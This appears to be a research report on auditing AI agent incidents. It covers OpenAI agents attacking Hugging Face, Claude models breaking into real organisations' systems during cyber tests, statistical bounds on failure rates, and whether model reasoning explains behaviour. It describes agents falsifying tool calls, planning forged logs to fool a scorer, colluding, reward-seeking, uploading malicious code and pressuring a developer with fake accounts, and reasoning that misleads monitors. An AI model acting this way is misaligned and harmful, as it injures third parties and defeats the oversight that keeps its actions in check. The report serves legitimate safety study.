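| The system altered it | Network or tool-provider logs that the agent cannot change | A recorded request that never arrived, or an unrecorded one that did |

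These comparisons work only if somebody kept the second record long enough, and they depend on how independent it is of the first. In the July incident, different software produced the message board and the transcripts, but both came from OpenAI, and the agents could write to the board as well as tamper with their transcripts. A company that wanted to hide something could in principle have trimmed both records to match. The investigators report no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

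Hugging Face held evidence that OpenAI did not control. For its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face had language models analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and from these it rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later, fuller reconstruction by Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The end date agrees with the transcripts, which show agents losing their access on July 13. Hugging Face could date the attacker's activity to the minute, while OpenAI's investigators had to estimate when each action took place.

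Outside evidence also connected the two companies' investigations. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

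A third party's records can contradict a developer's transcripts on particular points, but they cannot replace them. Hugging Face could not tell from its logs which model was behind the attack. It inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, judged that most were after information about the scorer. Some of Hugging Face's evidence was also within the agents' reach. The later reconstruction draws on logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used, and it includes only the actions the company could recover.

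### The model that read the records

Wijk and colleagues could not read most of this material themselves, because there were over a thousand transcripts and many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked passages by hand where they could, but say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

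The investigators caught some errors in the agents' work and expect there are others they missed. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no team of people could have covered the material in six days.

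The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this episode did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Such summaries could make the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was.

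GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. It had cooperated at length with other agents in activity that it described as out of bounds, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about such cooperation might prompt it to cover for the agents involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any. Hugging Face avoided this risk by chance. Hosted commercial models refused to process its attack data because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, on its own machines. An unrelated model has no obvious reason to shield the agents under investigation, though it can make ordinary mistakes just as easily.

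The model's errors weaken some findings more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the tracing test, but a person can quickly check whether a particular action posted a particular message. If the model overlooks a match, the estimate of coverage comes out too low, which makes the records look worse than they are. Errors in the searches for misconduct had the opposite effect, because a transcript counted as clean when the model overlooked a falsified tool call.

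## If no failure is found in the logs, what has been shown?

A search can also miss misconduct because nobody put the right transcripts into it. In July 2026 this happened to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's searches

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

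In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag, as in OpenAI's test. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither firm knew about it.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, all of which the July scan had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had relied on AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

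| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data; in one run, deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a software package that the fictional company's staff would install | Uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter a database |
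| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from aborting the task | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |

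Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many from non-cyber evaluations, training environments and sub-agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

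A clean result is hard to interpret until the auditor has said what would have counted as a failure, including how severe it had to be. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a further batch of cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18, which Anthropic discovered on September 28. These cases don't contradict the earlier result, which was qualified by severity, because Anthropic considers them much less serious than the break-ins. But anyone who had taken that result to mean that there was no other misconduct would have been wrong.

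### How low a failure rate can a clean sample establish?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its sessions, and an auditor examines *n* transcripts drawn independently and at random from those sessions. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean sample unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound:

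$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the detector catches only a share *r* of them (its recall), the chance that a given transcript contains a failure that the detector flags is *rp*, and the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). People still have to check the flags and discard the false alarms.

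With 10,000 clean transcripts and a recall of 0.6, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. For a service with a million sessions a day, that allows up to 500 failures a day. This is a limit rather than an estimate, so the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need five million clean transcripts, which is five full days of traffic.

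A correct bound on the failure rate can offer little reassurance, as Anthropic's July review shows. Six of the 141,006 runs contained one of the three incidents. An auditor who checked 10,000 of those runs at random with a perfect detector would have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six. With a recall of 0.6, that chance rises to 77%. The auditor would then have correctly reported a failure rate of at most 1 in 2,000, since the rate in that set was about 1 in 23,500, but would have missed intrusions into three organisations' systems.

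For harm this serious, searching every transcript makes more sense than sampling. The remaining uncertainty is how many failures the detector missed. If it catches each failure independently with probability *r* (its recall), it misses all of *F* failures with probability (1 − *r*) to the power *F*. At a recall of 0.6, the chance of missing all three of three failures is 6.4%, and the chance of missing all four of four is 2.6%. By the same 5% convention, a search of the complete record that finds nothing rules out four or more failures but not three, however many transcripts the record holds.

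### Where does the recall figure come from?

To measure recall, an auditor needs failures that somebody has already found. Anthropic's large search caught all four known incidents, but a detector with a true recall of only 0.47 would also catch all four about 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that recall is at least 0.9, an auditor would need a detector to catch 29 known failures out of 29.

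The four incidents are also a poor test set. They all occurred in one partner's exercises with the same kind of misconfiguration, and an earlier scan had already found each one. A failure that every scan misses never enters the test set, so recall measured on known cases is likely to be too high.

Anthropic also ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. The monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it should also flag unusually reckless actions. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the tool calls and results, the share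 rose to about 50%. The monitor would have flagged the research model's break-in, but probably only because that model eventually wrote about the harm.

Detecting two of three failures is weak evidence that recall (*r*) is 0.67. A true recall as low as 0.14 is also compatible with that result, and would make the upper bound on the failure rate about five times higher. An average recall also hides differences between kinds of failure. If the detector almost never catches failures in which the model's own reasoning leads it to conclude that nothing is real, then *r* for those failures is close to zero, and no practical number of clean transcripts will give a useful upper bound on their rate.

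An auditor can get a somewhat better figure by adding altered transcripts with known failures to the logs without telling the people searching them. Some of these failures should be ones that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Planted failures may still be easier to spot than real ones.

### Sessions that nobody sampled

The bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the sample. Statisticians call the list that defines this population the sampling frame. Suppose 2% of sessions run under a configuration that is missing from the frame, for example an older version of the system prompt. The auditor knows nothing about the failure rate there, which could be anything up to 100%. The overall bound is then

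$$0.98 \times \frac{1}{2000} + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2%, some forty times higher than before. At a million sessions a day, the ceiling goes from 500 failures to about 20,500. Reading more transcripts from the same frame won't bring it below 2%. A small sample from the missing part helps far more. Five hundred clean transcripts from the unsampled configuration, with the same recall of 0.6, would bring the overall bound below 0.07%. Dubois and colleagues give similar advice for exploring logs: if conversations about mental health crises make up only 5% of the total but are critical to the assessment, the analyst should sample them at a higher rate.

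That remedy requires knowing that the missing part exists. Anthropic's July frame included only runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which machines had internet access, so a frame based on the company's beliefs about that access was likely to omit runs for the same reason. The omission was discovered when staff compiled transcripts for an outsider. One case can't show that outside review generally reveals omissions. Still, comparing a frame with a second list made for a different purpose is an easy way to test it, and an auditor can ask for other lists, such as billing records or the scheduler's record of every run it started.

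A developer that chooses the frame can also narrow it without meaning to mislead anyone. Dubois and colleagues discarded incomplete runs in their refusal study, which is sensible when testing whether refusals lowered a score. Doing the same in a search for break-ins could be a serious mistake, because it could exclude runs like the Mythos 5 run, which timed out, and the Opus 4.6 run, which used up its token budget.

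Filters also narrow a search. The first pass over the 481 million transcripts removed 98% of them before Claude read any. That filter suited the question of whether models had reached the internet, but it would have been a poor way to find misconduct inside Anthropic's own network, where a transcript might contain no public address. The recall of a two-stage search is the product of each stage's recall, so if a filter keeps 90% of the failures and a reader recognises 60% of those, the search catches 54% of the failures.

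Readers need to know how a search was done to interpret even a careful negative finding. METR (2026) reported that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, and promised a fuller update. To put an upper bound on how often such hacking occurred, a reader would need to know how many runs the scan covered, which runs it left out and how often the detector catches a known intrusion.

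### Repeated runs and rare conditions

Ten thousand transcripts may contain much less information than the formula assumes. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents repeated one exercise, and all four attacked the same company because the fictional target had the same name. Those four runs are closer to one observation than to four. The same applies to runs without failures. Suppose an evaluator runs each of a benchmark's 40 tasks ten times and sees no failure. If the runs are independent, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, there are only 40 observations and the bound is 7.5%.

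Most cases lie in between. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs count as about 73 independent runs, and the bound is about 4%. Adding new tasks therefore lowers the bound faster than repeating old ones.

The bound covers behaviour triggered only by a rare condition, as long as that condition is as common in the sample as in use. If the condition occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, but the average failure rate is still low. The bound no longer holds if the condition becomes more common after the audit, or if an attacker discovers it and can produce it at will, as with a trigger that someone planted during training.

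Anthropic says it had never tested the conditions behind the break-ins, which were a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and simulated and had no solution within its scope. When it later built simulated exercises of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. So a behaviour that is very common in one situation can be absent from a large set of transcripts that doesn't include that situation. These percentages should be read with caution, since the automated auditor in these exercises tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in real use.

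### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

The 3/*n* calculation counts each clean transcript only as zero failures, even though one request may have had a 1-in-100 chance of producing a harmful answer and another practically none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and use it to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

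A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it for one specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Across many queries, most elicitation probabilities are tiny and a few are much larger. The forecast depends on how quickly the largest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

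To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of the distribution. If ψ*ₙ* is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a larger *n*, and converts the result back into a probability.

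Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-a-hundred query produces a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-a-thousand query with probability 10⁻⁴. If these two points lie on a straight line of this kind, the exponent shrinks to two thirds of its size with every tenfold increase in queries. It is about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and about −1.8 at 100,000, or roughly a 1 in 60 chance. The evaluator would almost certainly have seen no failure in the test, but can predict that a user with the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed after repeated tries.

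Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

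The errors varied widely around the average. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little absolute difference. The direction of the errors matters more for safety, and the method did well on this measure. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

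Those tests mostly used the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two given options.

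The experiments also included a forecast of the chance of at least one failure across all queries. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to fail. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

An auditor's main practical obstacle is getting access to the model. Stored transcripts contain only one answer per query, so the auditor has to be able to run the model again, and the version of the method that takes less computation also needs the model's word probabilities. The method would be much harder to apply to long agent runs than to single answers, because each repetition may take hours and needs a working copy of the environment.

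The method also shares the 3/*n* rule's weakest assumption, that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew their queries this way, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. The forecast accounts for more queries of a known kind, but it does not correct for a test sample that is unrepresentative of deployment.

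## Does the reasoning in a transcript explain the behaviour?

After a failure, investigators want to know why it happened, and the transcript often contains an explanation in the model's own words. In July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted such an explanation for incidents it had found. Two of the three models involved had written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic reported that its models believed this, "arguably reasonably", because the prompt had told them they had no internet access. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would be disposed to act in ways their developer did not intend.

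By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed "motivated reasoning" among the problems behind the incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) said the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | Anthropic's view in July | Anthropic's view in September |
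|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | It believed this, wrongly | It was biased in reading the evidence, and its stated confidence may not have been genuine |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company | It stopped on realising the target was real | It was biased in reading the evidence, and may have stopped by luck |
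| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | It recognised a real system and carried on | It recklessly failed to check whether it had permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | (Incident not yet found) | It never questioned its permission, though Anthropic had studied this case less |

The difference matters for prevention. If a false belief caused the attacks, sealed test environments and clearer prompts should be enough to stop them. If a model adopted the belief because it was already set on attacking, it might also attack when it has accurate information.

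### Reading the reasoning closely

At action 81 of almost 1,900, Mythos 5 met bot protection on the registration page of the software repository PyPI and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay. It then decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the date on the systems was 2026. It never seriously reconsidered whether the internet was real. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters.

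The research model took more care. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was a replica. Opus 4.7, which had no theory that the internet was a replica, noted that a database held data on 433 real users of an app and kept searching it for the flag.

This text shows that Mythos 5 reasoned badly, but not whether its reasoning was sincere. The model might have attacked because it misread the evidence, or it might have already been inclined to attack and misread the evidence in a way that justified doing so. The text would be much the same in either case. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work whether the network was real or simulated. This suggests indifference to whether the network was real, but the model was not considering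 a harmful action in any of the five.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model, Anthropic compared only the period in which the model was debating whether the system was real. Fresh copies read 66% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 31% for the original.

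So both models could recognise the evidence, but something in their context led them to read it differently. It is harder to say whether that amounts to bias. The context included a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to doubt that a realistic website is real, and builders of hacking exercises often add realistic details on purpose. Anthropic also asked the copies a direct question, while the original had only made remarks in passing. This difference in questioning can't account for much of the gap, because Mythos 5 called the evidence real in under 2% of the cases where it took a side.

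### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut the transcript off at a chosen point, add a message from a person, such as one asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sample the model's reply. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript. Shortly after the model committed to uploading malicious code, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the package, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. The figure rose to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the run into a summary to save space, which is odd if the answers reflect a settled belief.

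Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-ups and in 27% of those that described the reply as a private note. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or narrow its actions.

Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. Similarly, the research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer.

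These concessions are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic found that a general question often drew a different answer from a pointed one. Asking a model whether it has explained away the evidence suggests that it has, and a model inclined to agree with people may say yes regardless of what happened earlier. Contradictory answers are more informative. When Mythos 5 gives a 5% chance that its target is real, then lowers it to 1 or 2% under questioning without any new evidence, at least one of the figures is not an honest report of what it believes.

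### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling tests a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. The investigators choose a point shortly before a harmful action, edit the text up to that point, and have the model continue from there many times. When a continuation takes several steps, another model makes up the tool results. A model judge counts how often the harmful action occurs, and the investigators compare the counts for the edited and original text.

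For Mythos 5, the researchers made tool results look more real or more simulated, for example by changing the certificate information. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with signs of a real network, compared with about 11% otherwise. But it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. This is the most direct evidence against Anthropic's July account, because a large change in the model's stated belief had little effect on its behaviour.

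A blunter edit did change Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its beliefs therefore had some influence on what it did, but it took unmistakable evidence to change its behaviour.

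The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, to about 67%, as one would expect of a model that already knew the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. These results support the explanation in the model's reasoning, that it took the company to be part of the exercise. But a reader of the transcript could easily have missed how much the model's behaviour depended on permission, since it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

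The research model's written beliefs had a strong effect on its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company and stopped. When the investigators began its reasoning by stating that the situation was real, it backed off within ten actions every time. It never did so when they began by stating that the internet was simulated, and it did so 14% of the time with a neutral opening.

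With no edits, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. In July, Anthropic cited this model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, but it now thinks the decision may have been luck. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

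Resampling also has weaknesses. The model may detect something odd in the edited text, the invented tool results may be unrealistic, and the replay starts from a transcript that already contains many of the model's bad decisions. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates, because an error by the judge should affect both conditions.

### Momentum

Those earlier decisions may partly explain the behaviour. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

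The effect appeared again when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 from July 25 to 28 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the run the investigators studied most closely, the model mistook a stranger's software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for part of its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and, when the maintainer refused it, created fake accounts to press him to accept.

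Anthropic replayed this run too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model started the attack in 83% of replays, and in 13% when investigators had edited its notes to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives a rate of 0–13% for three other models replayed from the same point. Both uses of 13% may be right, or one outlet may have confused two comparisons.

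UK AISI found in its own tests that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it was repeatedly told that its targets were real people with no part in the evaluation. When asked whether proceeding would cause harm, it often agreed that it would, then proceeded. It also reasoned selectively about what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's conclusion that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet the model apparently still counted the developers as part of the test scenario. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation explains even less of the model's behaviour here than in the PyPI incident.

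### Looking at the model's activations

All the methods so far work with text. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activations for signs of doubts that the model had not written down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Another, the natural language autoencoder, produces an English paragraph describing what an activation seems to represent.

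Both gave faint signals. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's text referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 4% of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless.

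Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what is already clear from the text. For the research model, Anthropic found the rationalisation signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would never attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model admitted the target was real and stopped. This difference is some evidence that the signal reflects rationalisation, but it rests on only ten cases.

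The evidence from activations may be stronger for other models. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's testing of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that tools for reading activations regularly revealed representations of rule-breaking and concealment when the written reasoning showed no sign of either.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason for caution about the newer tools, but written reasoning and follow-up answers both depend on the model's own account of why it acted, and the accuracy and honesty of that account are in doubt. For questions about causes, resampling deserves more weight than Anthropic's ranking gives it, because it is the only one of these methods that changes a possible cause and measures what the model then does.

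### Experiments in which the cause is known

Nobody can score the reasoning in a real incident for accuracy, because nobody knows the true cause of the behaviour. Researchers can instead plant a cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) did this by asking models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

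Newer models have since replaced both, and answering a short question is very different from a long hacking run. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it can hardly plan hundreds of steps without writing some of the plan down. An auditor therefore can't apply the study's rates to an agent's transcript. The study does show that reasoning can look complete and still omit what decided the answer. Anthropic cites evaluations of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models still do not always write down everything they are thinking.

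The Mythos 5 experiments found a different mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. In the PyPI replays, the model's reasoning included the added information but its actions did not change, whereas in the hint study the added information changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. An auditor who checks only whether the reasoning mentions a relevant fact would catch the problem in the hint study but miss the one in the PyPI replays.

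### A replication that was itself a simulation

A handful of incidents can't establish how models generally behave, so Anthropic built exercises in which a language model simulated the environment. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third.

In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the remaining 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and less likely to cause harm when they did.

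The resampling results suggest that belief in a simulation may not cause the harm, since a model already inclined to proceed may produce the belief as an excuse. The models were also right that the exercise was a simulation, and if clumsy details gave it away, a model that noticed them had reasoned correctly. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic about whether newer models have lower rates because of improved training or because they notice that someone is testing them.

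Replays of the original incidents avoid part of this problem, because most of the text comes from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI upload, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 itself in about 23%. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours on the network, Opus 5 almost never declined. In these replays, each model inherited another model's earlier decisions, which it might not have made itself.

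### Reasoning that persuades a monitor

A model's explanation can mislead automated monitors, just as it misled Anthropic's staff in July. The company's offline monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions until Anthropic removed the model's reasoning. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. Opus 4.7 had written openly that its target was real, so its reasoning gave the monitor no similar grounds for overlooking them.

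Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a general warning from UK AISI that mistaken reasoning can make harmful actions look benign, which undermines any safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning. This can happen even when the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a poor remedy, however, because the research model's own writing about the harm probably alerted the monitor to its break-in. Another of Anthropic's classifiers, which checks proposed actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. An auditor can run a monitor on each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person read the cases where the verdicts differ.

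### What the reasoning did reveal

Much of what is known about both companies' incidents comes from the models' written reasoning. Without it, Anthropic could not have known that Mythos 5 had considered the possibility of a real attack and called it unacceptable, or that Opus 4.7 knew its victim was real. The resampling experiments also began with something a model had written. When a model writes that it believed it was in a simulation, an investigator has a hypothesis and a good idea of how to test it, but the text alone does not establish that the belief caused the behaviour. The results of such tests varied considerably across Anthropic's three models, and Opus 4.7's explanation largely held up but Mythos 5's largely did not.

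The agents that attacked Hugging Face often stated their intentions explicitly. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that they could forge a clean log for the scorer. They also wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that they were joining because it would help the other agents. They worked hard on ways to falsify their tool calls but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. One agent that was considering falsifying its tool calls wondered whether its thoughts were logged.

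The agents wrote that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and their conduct offers some independent support for that motive. By then they already had a way to compute the flags, so stolen answers would have gained them little. They also set up automatic tripwires that sent information about the scoring process back to the message board after an agent had submitted its work. An investigator who had never seen their reasoning could have reached a similar conclusion from these actions, though probably much more slowly.

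## What can training data and training records add?

The reasoning and actions of OpenAI's agents do not explain why so many separate agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. A tendency that appears in hundreds of runs probably comes from training. OpenAI's alignment researchers call this tendency reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They note that partly trained versions of several leading models reason openly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting.

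To trace such a tendency to its source, investigators need the training data (the text the model learned from) or the training records (whatever the developer kept about the process). For recent models, the most important records come from reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. An environment is a task together with its tools and scoring, and an episode is one attempt at it. A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without doing the task as intended. According to Fortune (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to their training environments as a source of the summer's problems.

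### Auditing games

Researchers can test how well investigators find a flaw by planting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it further to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not show whether the teams would have wrongly reported one.

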